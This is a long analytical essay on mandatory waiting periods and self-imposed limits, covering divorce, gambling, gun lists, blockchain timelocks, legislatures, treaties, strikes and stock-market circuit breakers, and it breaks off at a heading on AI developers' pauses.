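In South Korea, couples who agreed to divorce could once get a court's confirmation almost immediately. Some family courts began to impose a short wait in 2005, and since 2008 national law has required three months for parents of young children and one month for most other couples. In *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (2013), Jungmin Lee compared places that adopted the wait at different times and found that it reduced divorces. Divorces had peaked in 2003 and were already falling, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed part of that decline to the wait.

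China introduced its wait everywhere at once, on 1 January 2021, so there are no Chinese provinces without it to use as a comparison. Couples who agree to divorce must apply together at a registry office and then wait 30 days, during which either spouse can withdraw the application. Both must then return within the next 30 days to collect the certificate, or the application lapses. Spouses who cannot agree can sue for divorce instead, and the 30-day rule does not apply to them. The Ministry of Civil Affairs publishes figures for both routes:

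| Year | Divorces at registry offices | Divorces through the courts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.74 million | 0.60 million | 4.34 million |
| 2021 | 2.14 million | 0.70 million | 2.84 million |
| 2022 | 2.10 million | 0.78 million | 2.88 million |
| 2023 | 2.59 million | 1.01 million | 3.61 million |

Divorces at registry offices fell by 43% in the first year. Postponement can explain only a small part of this. If every couple had divorced a month later than planned, the 2021 total would have fallen by about one month's divorces, or 8%, and the 2022 total would not have changed. Some couples may also have hurried to divorce before the rule began, which would have lowered the figure for 2021 but probably not for 2022.

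Couples switching to the courts explain little of the first year's fall in registry-office divorces, but more of the fall that remained later. In 2021, registry offices handled 1.6 million fewer divorces than in 2020, while the courts granted only about 100,000 more. By 2023, registry offices were still 1.1 million below their 2020 level, and the courts were 400,000 above theirs. If all the extra court cases came from couples who would otherwise have gone to a registry office, they would offset more than a third of the fall. But some of the increase may be a recovery from 2020, when the pandemic had also disrupted the courts.

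The remaining fall doesn't prove that so many marriages recovered, because lockdowns also kept some couples from divorcing in 2021 and 2022. The jump in 2023 may include people who had put it off. The number of new marriages had also been falling for years, leaving fewer recent marriages to end. To find out how many divorces the wait prevented, researchers would have to follow couples who let an application lapse and see how many were still married several years later.

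Even that would not show that both spouses had reconsidered. The Chinese rule requires both of them to agree twice, so either can stop the process by withdrawing or not turning up. This makes it stricter than a waiting period in which only one person has to be sure. If a husband stops the process, a wife who still wants to leave has to sue, and Chinese courts often reject a first petition. She appears in the statistics as married, whether the couple has made up or her husband has refused to let her go.

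### Changing minds or adding cost

The best way to find out whether a wait changes minds is to vary the time and the effort separately, as Myers could by comparing waits that require one trip with waits that require two. Nobody has done this for guns, because a buyer who has to wait nearly always has to visit the shop twice. Hadah and colleagues compared waits of different lengths and found that each additional day was associated with fewer gun suicides. That would suggest that time matters, since a seven-day wait takes no more trips than a three-day one. But the result comes from the same data as their implausible figures for white people, so it needs to be confirmed with other data.

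People's behavior after the wait also helps show whether the delay changed their minds or only obstructed them. People who have reconsidered stop trying, while those who were only obstructed look for another way or act later. More second-trimester abortions and more divorce suits are both signs of obstruction. Most studies find no rise in suicides by other methods to match the fall in gun suicides, which is consistent with a crisis that has passed.

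These results also suggest that a wait is most likely to change minds when it begins soon after the impulse. A person in crisis may go from the idea of suicide to a gun shop within a day, so most of the legal wait is extra time to reconsider. A woman has usually been thinking about her pregnancy for days or weeks before she calls a clinic, and a patient who asks for help to die has often been ill for months, so another day or fortnight adds little. Similarly, the Victorian builders' customers who had doubts had dropped out long before the right to cancel began.

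Lawmakers can reduce the burden without shortening the time to think. They can start the waiting period at the first phone call, let people complete the first step from home, and ensure that offices or clinics have appointments available when the wait ends. They can also have someone grant waivers based on a fact, such as how long a patient has left to live, rather than on how urgently the person wants to go ahead. Such a wait would do little harm even if it changed few minds. If the number of people going through with the act then returned to its old level, that would be good evidence that the effort of complying, rather than the time to think, had been stopping them.

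## Limits people set for themselves and can lift only after a wait

The waits in those laws apply to everyone, including people who never wanted one. Some people instead set a limit for themselves while they are calm, and have to wait only if they later want to loosen it. They are in much the same position as an organisation bound by its own criteria, because whoever set the limit may later want to remove it.

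### Gambling limits

Online gamblers in Britain can limit how much money they pay into an account over 24 hours, a week or a month. The Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* contains the wording in force since 30 September 2026, which requires operators to apply any reduction immediately. A customer who asks for a higher limit must wait at least 24 hours and then confirm the request, or the old limit stays in place.

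Suppose a customer reaches their £200 monthly limit on the night of the 10th while trying to win back losses. They can't pay in any more that night, but 24 hours later they can confirm a higher limit and keep gambling, so the monthly limit guarantees only a day's break. That is probably long enough for the excitement of one session to fade, but the customer may be just as worried about the lost money the next evening.

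The confirmation matters because if the increase took effect automatically after 24 hours, a customer who changed their mind but forgot to cancel would still have the higher limit the next time they were losing. However, the rules set no deadline for confirming. If an operator keeps requests open for weeks, a customer could request an increase while calm and confirm it later while losing.

Few customers set limits without encouragement. Heirene and Gainsbury (2021), in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, sent messages about limits to randomly chosen customers of Australian gambling sites, which only slightly increased the number who set one. Customers who set limits bet and lost less than those who did not. The limits may not have caused this difference, because the researchers randomised only the messages, and customers who had already decided to cut down may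 have been more likely to set a limit.

A Finnish trial avoided this problem by comparing everyone the operator prompted to set a deposit limit with everyone it did not. For 90 days, the trial followed 4,328 new customers who preferred online slot machines (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019, *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*). The prompted customers lost about as much as the others, but limits could still reduce losses. If a prompt persuades an extra 10 customers in 100 to set a limit, and each of them then loses 30% less, the average loss falls by only 3%, which a trial could easily miss because gamblers' losses vary so much.

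The form can also affect how strict a limit people choose. In a trial with a large British operator, the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that tests ways of changing behaviour, found that small changes to the form led customers to set limits almost 50% lower. The original form may have "anchored" customers to high amounts. Operators must now provide an empty box for the amount and make setting a limit the default choice when a customer registers or first pays in. In online trials with 2,114 British adults, the team also found that people chose lower limits when a limit was compulsory and the form started at £50. About six in ten supported a compulsory limit.

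These trials show how to get people to set limits, but not whether the 24-hour wait changes their minds about raising them. To find out, researchers would need to know how many customers ask for an increase and never confirm it, which operators should be able to work out from their own records. But customers who ask again a few days later or open an account elsewhere have probably not changed their minds.

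Customers can easily open an account elsewhere. About 7 million people in Britain hold some 23 million active online gambling accounts, an average of more than three each, according to the Behavioural Insights Team. British rules only require a limit to cover the account where the customer sets it. Australia's limits also apply to one operator at a time (Hing, Browne and colleagues, 2021, *A behavioural trial of voluntary opt-out pre-commitment for online wagering in Australia*). When a customer reaches a limit on one site and moves to another, the limit looks like a success in the first operator's records, which can't show how much people switch.

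Banks could close part of this gap by limiting a customer's total payments to gambling companies. In a survey of 2,185 frequent online gamblers in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling* (2023), six in ten paid in from a single bank account. A limit at that bank would cover all of these gamblers' online gambling deposits unless they started using another account. Only two British banks offered such a limit at the time, though most offered a complete block on gambling payments.

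### Voluntary lists for gun buyers

Several American states let people put their own names on a list that stops licensed dealers from selling them a gun. Fredrick Vars, a law professor at the University of Alabama, came up with the idea. Campaigners call this kind of law Donna's Law after Donna Nathan, a woman with bipolar disorder who killed herself in 2018 shortly after buying a gun. According to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, she had been in and out of psychiatric hospitals for three months.

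Because people can leave the lists by asking, McInnis, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Suicide prevention and mood disorders*, wondered whether the lists are just waiting periods. Ayres (2019), in *Libertarian Gun Control*, accepts that they are, and described his proposed 21-day wait to leave as letting people opt in to a waiting period. Unlike the waits that some states impose on all gun buyers, it burdens only people who ask for it.

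The states differ in when the wait starts as well as how long it lasts. The Code of Virginia's *Virginia Voluntary Do Not Sell Firearms List* (2020) requires the police to keep a name on the list for 21 days after they receive a request to remove it. The Revised Code of Washington's *Voluntary waiver of firearm rights* makes people wait seven days after joining its list before they can ask to leave, and then gives the police up to seven days to remove them.

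The Utah Code (2025) offers two lists. A person's time on the first ends after 180 days unless they extend it, and they can ask to leave after 30 days. The second has no end date, and they can ask to leave after 90 days. Utah then removes the name after three business days, according to an earlier version of the law on FindLaw.

| List | Earliest removal for someone who joined today | Minimum wait for someone who joined a year ago |
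|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 21 days | 21 days |
| Washington | 7 days | None, but the police may take up to 7 days |
| Utah, 180-day list | 30 days plus 3 business days | Already off the list unless they extended it |
| Utah, indefinite list | 90 days plus 3 business days | 3 business days |

Washington's list and Utah's indefinite list protect people best just after they join, when they are probably most determined not to buy a gun. Somebody whose depression returns a year later can leave Washington's list as soon as the police process the form. Virginia's 21-day wait starts with the request to leave, so it protects people whenever they ask to be removed. Colorado chose the same design with a longer wait. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Voluntary Do-Not-Sell Act* (2025), a name stays on the list for 30 days after the state accepts the removal request. In early 2026 the state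 expected to open its list by the end of the year, according to Cooke's *Colorado’s ‘do not sell’ firearms registry on pace to go live*.

Three weeks is far longer than many suicidal crises last. The University of Alabama School of Law's *Study Supports Do Not Sell Voluntary Waiting Period for Gun Sales* cites research in which most survivors of suicide attempts with guns reported having suicidal thoughts for less than a day. But Nathan's illness had been severe for months, and someone like her might still be at risk after the wait.

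None of these laws requires people to confirm at the end of the wait that they still want to leave. Someone in Virginia who sends in the form during a crisis and feels better a week later still comes off the list unless they remember to act, and then has no protection in the next crisis. Requiring a second form at the end of the wait, like the confirmation in British gambling, would keep them on the list by default.

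Washington and Colorado deal with this partly by letting people name a relative, doctor or other contact, whom the state will tell if they ask to have their names removed. Ayres saw this as an important use of the 21 days, because a doctor would have time to find out whether the patient was in danger. The contact has about a month in Colorado, but in Washington the police may already have removed the name by the time the contact reaches the person.

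Very few people have joined the state lists that let them ban themselves from buying guns. The Trace counted 132 in Washington, Utah and Virginia by October 2024, 13 of whom had later left. *Coloradans Will Soon Be Able to Ban Themselves From Owning Guns* (2026), on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, reports that Virginia's list grew from 24 names in August 2022 to 56 in June 2025. The later figure is about one in 120,000 of the state's adults.

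Surveys had suggested far more interest. For *Willingness of mentally ill individuals to sign up for a novel proposal*, Vars, Mccullumsmith and colleagues approached 240 patients at one inpatient psychiatric unit and two outpatient clinics in Alabama. Of the 200 who filled in the anonymous questionnaire, 46% said they would put their names on a list. The survey described two ways to get off the list, a seven-day wait or a hearing before a judge, and patients slightly preferred the wait. In a separate online survey that Ayres reports, more than 40% of people who said they had been diagnosed with a mental disorder were willing to give up their right to have guns.

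Ticking a box on a questionnaire is much easier than joining a real list. Virginia requires a written application with a copy of an identity document, and Washington at first required people to go to a courthouse. Registrations rose by more than 50% after Washington added an online form, according to Cooke, but The Trace reports that only 13 people joined in 2023, the record year. It is also illegal for people on the lists in Virginia, Washington and Utah to keep guns they already have, which is a much bigger sacrifice than not buying another.

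Many people have probably never heard of the lists. *Mitigating Firearm Suicide with Trusted Messengers in Health Care* (Ulrich and Devaney, 2025) discusses a survey of Virginia psychiatrists in which more than 90% did not know about the state's list, though more than 80% thought such a list useful. If psychiatrists don't know about the list, few patients will hear of it from them.

The lists have too few members to show yet whether they prevent suicides. Bearing Arms points out that suicides have risen in Virginia since the law took effect, but 56 people are far too few to affect the state's rate noticeably. The small number who left doesn't prove that the wait works either, since nobody has reported how many of those who stayed ever wanted to buy a gun.

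### Delays written into software

A gambling company or a police force enforces the waits described so far. Some financial services run on a blockchain, a record kept jointly by many computers, and their software enforces the wait itself. People who hold the service's tokens vote on changes to its code. An approved change goes into a *timelock*, a program that holds it in public view for a fixed time before anyone can put it into effect. During that time, users can read the change, object to it or take their money out.

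Compound, a lending service, has used a timelock that delays approved changes by at least two days. Its token holders can vote to change the length of the delay, but that change must go through the timelock too, and the code doesn't let them set the delay below two days. They therefore can't remove the delay to rush another change through. An approved change expires if nobody carries it out within 14 days of the end of the delay, so people can't stockpile approvals.

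The wait helped Compound in July 2024. A group of large token holders narrowly won a vote to move tokens worth about $24 million into an investment product the group had created. Other holders called it a takeover and began to organise against it. Before the change took effect, the two sides reached a deal, and the group's leader cancelled the proposal in return for work on a scheme to pay token holders a share of the service's income. The wait gave opponents time to bargain, though they had to make a concession and might have reached the deal without the wait.

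An attacker used an emergency power to get around the delay at Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. Changes there normally needed about a week of voting, but a two-thirds majority, which was supposed to prove an emergency, could put one into effect after only a day. In April 2022 the attacker posted a harmful proposal, and nobody recognised the danger during the day it was public. The attacker then borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds to buy enough votes to pass it. The proposal transferred the project's funds to the attacker, who repaid the loan and kept roughly $76 million. Beanstalk lost about $180 million in all.

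An emergency power is safer if it can only make things stricter. Compound gave a small group the power to immediately pause new loans and some other activities, but not to move anyone's money. If the group panics, the service stops for a while, and the token holders can restart it.

In September 2021, an update that Compound had approved paid some users far too many tokens because of a mistake no one had caught during the vote or the public wait. The group's emergency power didn't cover these payments, so the repair had to go through the full process of about a week, while tokens worth tens of millions of dollars were at risk. A delay on every change also delays repairs, unless the designers have planned in advance for what someone may need to stop.

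### Tightening at once and loosening late

The delay should apply to loosening a limit because that is usually what people want to do in the heat of the moment. Making a limit too strict is also easier to fix than making it too loose. A gambler who sets a £5 limit in disgust after a loss can raise it the next day. If increases took effect at once, a gambler on a losing streak could lose a month's rent before changing their mind.

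But a longer wait to loosen a limit also makes people less willing to set a strict one. A gambler who could raise a limit only after a year might set a very high one, or none. An organisation may likewise write vague criteria because it knows strict ones will be hard to change. So the best wait is probably shorter than the one that would prevent the most mistakes among people who had already agreed to it.

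The rule also requires everyone to agree on which changes loosen the limit, which can be unclear even with money. Under the British definition, a deposit limit counts everything a customer pays in, while a net limit subtracts what they withdraw. A customer who pays in £100 and withdraws £60 has reached a £100 deposit limit, but could pay in another £60 under a £100 net limit. Switching from a deposit limit to a net limit would therefore loosen the restriction without changing the number. The Gambling Commission now lets operators use the name "deposit limit" only for the stricter kind. Such changes are harder to spot when an organisation's criteria depend on judgment rather than sums of money, and somebody has to decide whether a change presented as a "clarification" should wait.

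People who choose a limit know they have a problem and want help with it, so they are less likely to look for a way round the wait than people who have a limit imposed on them. Ulrich and Devaney note that the gun lists depend on people recognising their own risk, so the lists miss anyone who does not see a crisis coming. In an organisation, managers who inherited a strict rule may put more effort into getting round it than a gambler who set their own limit.

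## Delay rules in parliaments, treaties, strikes and stock markets

Public bodies have required delays for more than a century before acts as different as amending a constitution, going to war, calling a strike and selling shares. The people who decide in these cases face rivals and deadlines, so they resemble a company's managers more than shoppers or patients do. But the evidence is weaker, because most of these rules have been applied only a few times, nearly always in unusual disputes, and historians can only guess what would have happened without them.

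### The House of Lords

Britain's unelected upper house, the House of Lords, could once veto any bill. After it blocked the 1909 budget, the Parliament Act of 1911 reduced this to a power to delay most bills for up to two parliamentary sessions. A second Act in 1949 cut the delay to one year. According to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*, a bill that the Lords reject in two successive sessions can become law without them if the elected House of Commons passes it both times. At least a year must separate the Commons' vote on the principle of the bill in the first session from its final vote in the second. Together with the other time limits, this rule lets the Lords hold up a bill for at least 13 months.

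Governments have forced only seven bills through this way, four of them since 1949. Those four allowed prosecutions for Nazi war crimes, changed the voting system for European elections, lowered the age of consent for gay men and banned hunting with dogs. The Lords agreed to three more bills when they came back for a second session. UK Parliament lists these as a Scottish temperance bill from 1913 and two from the 1970s, on trade unions and on the aircraft and shipbuilding industries.

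In all ten cases, the Commons still wanted the bill after the wait. But the count leaves out bills that a government dropped or amended because it changed its mind. The Lords may also give way early. The Institute for Government points out that they see little merit in defeating a bill that the government can bring back a year later, when they will be powerless to stop it.

The rule doesn't encourage much rewriting, because the Commons has to pass the same bill in the second session, apart from updates and changes the Lords proposed. The Commons can also send the Lords a list of compromises it would accept. Still, the 13-month delay is mostly a test of whether the Commons still wants the bill.

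A long delay also gives opponents time to organise. The Lords first rejected a bill for Irish self-government in January 1913, when everyone knew it could become law the following year. That month, unionists in the north of Ireland formed the Ulster Volunteer Force, and in April 1914 they smuggled in about 25,000 rifles. They would still have resisted if the bill had passed faster, but they would probably have had fewer guns. The bill became law that September, but Parliament suspended it because of the First World War and it never took effect.

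The House of Lords' power to delay a bill becomes a veto near the end of a parliament. In 2024 the UK government wanted to pass a bill to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. Only nine months remained before Parliament had to dissolve for an election, too few to complete the 13-month procedure for overriding the Lords (Hansard Society, 2024). The Lords let the bill through in April, but they could have killed it by holding out.

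A recent case looks more like a change of mind. In June 2025, the Commons voted by 314 to 291 to pass a bill allowing assisted dying. The bill ran out of time in the Lords after a group of members proposed hundreds of amendments (Macdonald, 2026, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*). If the Commons had passed it again unchanged, the bill's supporters could have tried to use the Parliament Acts. Instead, MPs rejected it on 11 September 2026 (PoliticsHome, 2026, *MPs Vote Down Assisted Dying Bill*) by 286 votes to 270 (Zhu, 2026, *Assisted dying bill’s defeat is a victory for human dignity*).

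When the same people were asked again more than a year later, they gave a different answer. The bill lost because votes for it had fallen by 44, while votes against it had also fallen, by five. The totals can't show whether former supporters had changed their minds or just stayed away. Some may have learned something from the debate in the Lords, and others may not have wanted another fight between the two houses.

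### Two votes with an election between them

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, can amend the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with an election between the votes. *The Instrument of Government* (2024), the main part of the constitution, also requires at least nine months between the proposal's arrival in the chamber and the election. The Riksdag's Committee on the Constitution can shorten this period only if five-sixths of its members agree. The Riksdag's *Vilande grundlagsändringar* (2026) explains that the procedure is meant to protect democracy and leave time for reflection.

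An election between the two votes delays the second vote and also lets voters replace the people who will cast it. The two votes can be less than six months apart. The Riksdag first voted to put a right to abortion in the constitution on 20 May 2026 and confirmed the change on 11 November, according to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026).

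Until now, a simple majority has been enough both times. A party or coalition that wins an election could therefore change the constitution freely if it had held the first vote beforehand. On 4 November 2026 the Riksdag raised the threshold. From April 2027, an amendment will need the support of at least half of all members in the first vote and two-thirds in the second, according to the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026). Sweden's lawmakers kept the delay and added a stricter limit, as did the people who made rules for strangers in Grossmann's box-opening game.

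Sweden's parliament passed the change under the old rule, but the vote would also have met the new two-thirds requirement. At least 243 of the 349 members voted for it, more than the 233 needed. All 61 Sweden Democrats who took part voted against it. In 2023, every member of the inquiry that proposed the stricter rule had supported it, including two Sweden Democrats, according to 2020 års grundlagskommitté's *Förstärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* (2023). The party may have changed its position, or those two members may never have represented the rest of the party.

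### Sweden's twelve-month hold

Sweden has a separate delay for ordinary laws that limit rights such as free speech, privacy and freedom of movement. Ten members can ask for a hold of at least twelve months, counted from the day the first committee report on the bill reaches the chamber. The chamber can pass the bill at once only if five-sixths of those voting support it, so if everyone votes, 59 of the 349 members can keep the bill on hold. The Committee on the Constitution decides whether the rule applies. Exceptions include laws on house searches and laws that extend an existing law by up to two years.

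In June 2007 members used the rule to delay parts of a bill that would let the FRA, Sweden's signals intelligence agency, search phone and internet traffic crossing the border by cable. The hold ran for twelve months from 11 June, according to the Riksdag's *Lag om signalspaning m.m. (förnyad behandling)* (2008). When the defence committee approved the bill again a year later, The Local's *Sweden closer to new wire-tapping law* (2008) reported that the delay had not changed the bill's nature.

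On 18 June 2008, after the bill had waited a year, the chamber sent it back to the committee, which finished a new report the same day. The committee still supported the bill but now told the government to propose further safeguards by the autumn, including a court-like board to approve the searches. According to the Riksdag's record of the debate, members agreed to decide after the report had been presented to the chamber only once, skipping the usual interval, so they had only hours to consider the new safeguards. The law passed by 143 votes to 138.

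More changes followed the vote. That summer EDRi (2008), a network of digital rights groups, reported that six liberal members were willing to support a motion to recall the law. The governing parties then negotiated a revised version, which created a special court to authorise all interception, according to the Swedish newspaper Flamman. The hold may have contributed by forcing a second vote after critics had time to organise. But the largest concessions came when the public was angriest, so a calm year of reflection doesn't explain them.

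Sweden also used the hold in March 2011 for a bill requiring phone and internet companies to store records of their customers' communications. An EU directive required such a law, and Sweden was already more than three years late. A sixth of the members postponed the bill by a year (Court of Justice, *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber), 30 May 2013*, 2013), and the Riksdag passed it in March 2012. Sweden argued that the delay reflected an unusually difficult debate about privacy, but the EU's highest court ordered it to pay €3 million (European Court of Justice, 2013).

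The hold was responsible for only part of that penalty, because Sweden had missed the deadline long before. The most important new information came two years after the twelve-month hold ended, too late for members to use. In April 2014 the same court struck down the directive because it interfered too much with people's privacy, which was the problem that had worried the members who asked for more time.

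These cases provide little evidence about whether delays improve laws. To find out, researchers would need a measure of a law's quality that both sides accept, and a set of similar bills that were not delayed. Neither Britain nor Sweden provides such a comparison, because members of parliament choose which bills to delay and mostly pick those they strongly oppose.

### Who can skip the wait

Lawmakers sometimes need to act within hours. In April 2025 the British Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law that same day to stop a steelworks from closing. A long compulsory wait would have defeated the purpose, because letting the furnaces go cold could have damaged them beyond repair. But a legislature that can easily skip its own delay may do so whenever waiting is inconvenient.

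In 2016, California voters amended the state constitution to require that the final text of a bill be in print and online for 72 hours before either house can pass it. A house can skip the wait only if the governor declares a state of emergency and states in writing that the bill can't wait, and two-thirds of the house's members then agree in a separate vote. The legislature used this exception in March 2020 to pass emergency spending on the coronavirus pandemic.

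The US House of Representatives also has a 72-hour rule, but a simple majority can set it aside, and often does. In December 2020 the House passed a 5,593-page package of spending and pandemic relief within hours of publishing it. Nearly every member who wanted the bill had a reason to skip the wait, because government funding was about to run out.

Even a strict waiver doesn't help if lawmakers can follow the wording of a rule without the delay it was meant to impose. California's constitution also stops either house from acting on a new bill for 30 days unless three-quarters of its members agree. In August 2025 the majority, which wanted to redraw the state's congressional districts quickly, put the new text into bills that members had introduced months earlier, published them on a Monday and passed them on the Thursday. This satisfied the 72-hour rule and avoided the 30-day one. Republican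 members asked the state's supreme court to stop the vote, but it declined.

The 72 hours are also short compared with the time it takes to change a lawmaker's mind. But they give journalists and lobbyists time to find an unwelcome clause and warn others about it, so the rule probably works mainly by informing opponents. It may also have moved last-minute deals at the end of a session three days earlier without making them any less rushed.

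The safest waivers depend on something the majority doesn't control, such as the doctor's forecast that exempts dying patients from Oregon's wait for assisted death. California's waiver comes close because the governor has to take part, but a governor from the majority party may be in the same hurry. Requiring a large majority means that at least some opponents must agree. Sweden chose this approach in November 2026, when it amended its constitution to prepare for serious peacetime crises. A qualified majority of the Riksdag can now give the government special powers to make regulations, according to the Riksdag's *Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap (vilande grundlagsförslag m.m.)* (2026). Members agreed on the terms before they knew who would govern in the next emergency.

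### A year's wait before war

William Jennings Bryan, the American secretary of state from 1913 to 1915, negotiated about thirty treaties in 1913 and 1914 that required a delay before war. About twenty came into force. If diplomacy failed to settle a dispute, the two countries had to submit it to a five-member commission, which had a year to investigate and report. Neither country could go to war before the commission reported, but afterwards each was free to act as it chose. Bryan hoped that the year would let tempers cool and the facts come out.

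Germany never signed such a treaty. After a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, killing 128 Americans, Bryan wanted President Woodrow Wilson to offer Germany an investigation anyway. Wilson sent stern notes instead, and Bryan resigned in June. The United States stayed out of the war for almost two more years, longer than Bryan's treaties would have required. By then the anger of 1915 was no longer the main issue, because the country joined after Germany resumed unrestricted submarine attacks, which a year's delay would not have stopped.

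Governments did not use Bryan's commissions for decades. Italy had signed a treaty, but it declared war on the United States in December 1941 without waiting for an investigation. They first used one in 1990, in a dispute that nobody feared would lead to war. The United States and Chile asked a commission to decide how much Chile should pay for the murder of Orlando Letelier, an exiled Chilean politician, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt in Washington in 1976.

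Most of the countries with treaties never went to war with the United States, but that is poor evidence that the treaties worked. Governments were most willing to sign with countries they did not expect to fight, and Britain and the United States would probably have stayed at peace anyway.

The founders of the League of Nations used a similar idea after the First World War. League members agreed to submit serious disputes to arbitration or to the League's council, and not to go to war until three months after the decision. Italian and Ethiopian troops clashed in December 1934, and arbitrators spent much of the next year on the dispute. Meanwhile, Italy shipped a large army to its colonies bordering Ethiopia, and it invaded in October 1935. The Italian government was not acting in a passing anger that a delay could cool. It used the time to prepare, and Ethiopia had far fewer resources to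 do the same.

### Eighty days before a strike

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets an American president ask a court to stop a strike, or an employer's lockout, for 80 days if it would endanger the nation's health or safety. The president must first appoint a board of inquiry to report on the dispute. If the court agrees, the workers go back to their jobs while the two sides keep negotiating. After 60 days the board reports again, and the workers then vote in a secret ballot on the employer's last offer. If they reject it and no deal follows, they can strike once the 80 days end.

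Presidents have begun this process about three dozen times. The ballot was included on the theory that workers might be readier to settle than their union leaders, but it usually made a settlement less likely, because voting against the offer was an easy way to support the union. On the West Coast in 1948, none of the more than 26,000 eligible dockworkers voted, and they went on strike for 95 days when the injunction ended. East Coast dockworkers also struck again after injunctions in 1962 and 1968.

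In other disputes the two sides settled during the 80 days. In 2002 President George W. Bush used the law to end a lockout at West Coast ports, and the employers and the union reached a deal in November, before the injunction ran out. The delay kept the ports open and left time to bargain. But federal mediators were also helping, and both sides knew that Congress might step in, so nobody can say whether the delay produced the agreement.

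A fixed delay can also postpone serious bargaining, because negotiators often keep their best offer until the last moment. American railways have separate rules, which imposed a final 30-day cooling-off period on a national pay dispute in 2022. The companies and unions announced a tentative deal the day before the period ended. Members of several unions then voted the deal down, and Congress imposed it in December.

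Canada allows a better comparison, because its provinces have different strike laws and have changed them at different times. In many provinces, a union can't strike until a government conciliator has tried to settle the dispute and a set number of days has passed. In *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages*, Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy (1999) studied large private-sector contract negotiations from 1967 to 1993. They found that conciliation policies had done little to reduce the cost of strikes. Bans on hiring replacement workers were associated with higher wages and longer, more frequent strikes.

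This is stronger evidence than the Taft-Hartley cases, where presidents intervene only in the worst disputes. But the provinces did not choose their laws at random. Governments worried about strikes may be the most likely to require conciliation, which would make it look less effective than it is. Still, the result fits the simple explanation that strikes usually come from a disagreement about money. Workers who want a larger share of the profits will still want it after the wait, much as a lasting change of preferences survives delay in Elster's theory.

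A delay can change which side wins a strike. Customers who know when an injunction will end can stock up beforehand, so the strike does the employer less damage. A union might use the same weeks to build up its strike fund. In either case, the terms of the deal may depend more on preparation than on careful thought.

### Trading halts and the magnet effect

Stock exchanges use some of the shortest mandatory delays. A circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall by a set amount, to give investors time to check the news and find the money to buy. American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by almost 23% in one day. Under the current rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

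Investors who see a trading halt coming may hurry to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn towards the limit. Suppose an index has fallen by 6.5% and the market will close for the day at 7%. An investor thinks there is a 50% chance of a closure, after which the shares would open 4% lower. Waiting therefore costs 2% on average, so selling now makes sense even at a 1% discount. If enough investors do this, they cause the closure they feared. If the halt would last only 15 minutes and the likely drop were 0.5%, waiting would cost just 0.25% on average, and the investor would hold on to the shares.

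China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index reached the first limit in the early afternoon and the second about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both limits within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

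The speed of the second fall suggests a rush to sell. The two limits were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to do it immediately. But investors had other reasons to sell that week. China's currency was falling, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On 11 January, with no circuit breaker in place, the index fell by another 5%. The rule probably sped up the first falls, but it did not cause the pessimism behind them.

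Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model in which a rush to sell can happen without panic. Some investors are more optimistic than others and borrow money to hold extra shares. Bad news during a halt could wipe them out because they can't sell, so they have to pay off their debts before it begins. To do this, they sell shares to the pessimists, who will buy only at a lower price. As the index approaches the limit, a halt becomes more likely and investors adjust earlier. The circuit breaker therefore lowers prices, makes them swing more and raises the chance of reaching the limit.

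In this model the halt has no offsetting benefit, such as giving confused investors time to find out what is going on. The model shows how a halt can cause a rush, but not how large the effect is in a real market.

Studies of real markets have had mixed results. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, looked at Taiwan, where a share could not rise or fall by more than 7% in a day. Prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence of this near the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into an auction lasting a few minutes and then traded again. The difference fits the example above, since investors have less reason to rush to trade before a short halt than before a long one.

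The American experience in March 2020 also fits. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days that month, halting trading each time, but it never reached the second limit of 13%. The limits were six percentage points apart, compared with two in China, so a second halt was a more distant threat. The index did come close on 16 March, when it closed 12% down. The central bank was also intervening heavily at the time, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the pauses.

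A market regulator could test delays much more rigorously than a parliament could. It could give a random half of an exchange's shares a longer halt, or a wider gap between limits, and compare how prices in the two halves behave near the limit. The American regulator has already run such experiments on other trading rules, including the minimum amount by which a share price can move. A trial of halts on individual shares could show whether a pause helps investors think or makes them sell sooner, although it would reveal less about a crash, when all shares fall at once.

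## What AI developers have delayed, and how they change their own rules

An exchange sets rules in advance for when traders must stop, whereas AI developers usually decide for themselves when to stop, often after something has gone wrong. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, postponed training and releases, but their managers decided on nearly all of these delays at the time rather than following a rule set in advance. Only one of the delays applies again, at the same length, to each new model.

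### OpenAI's pauses

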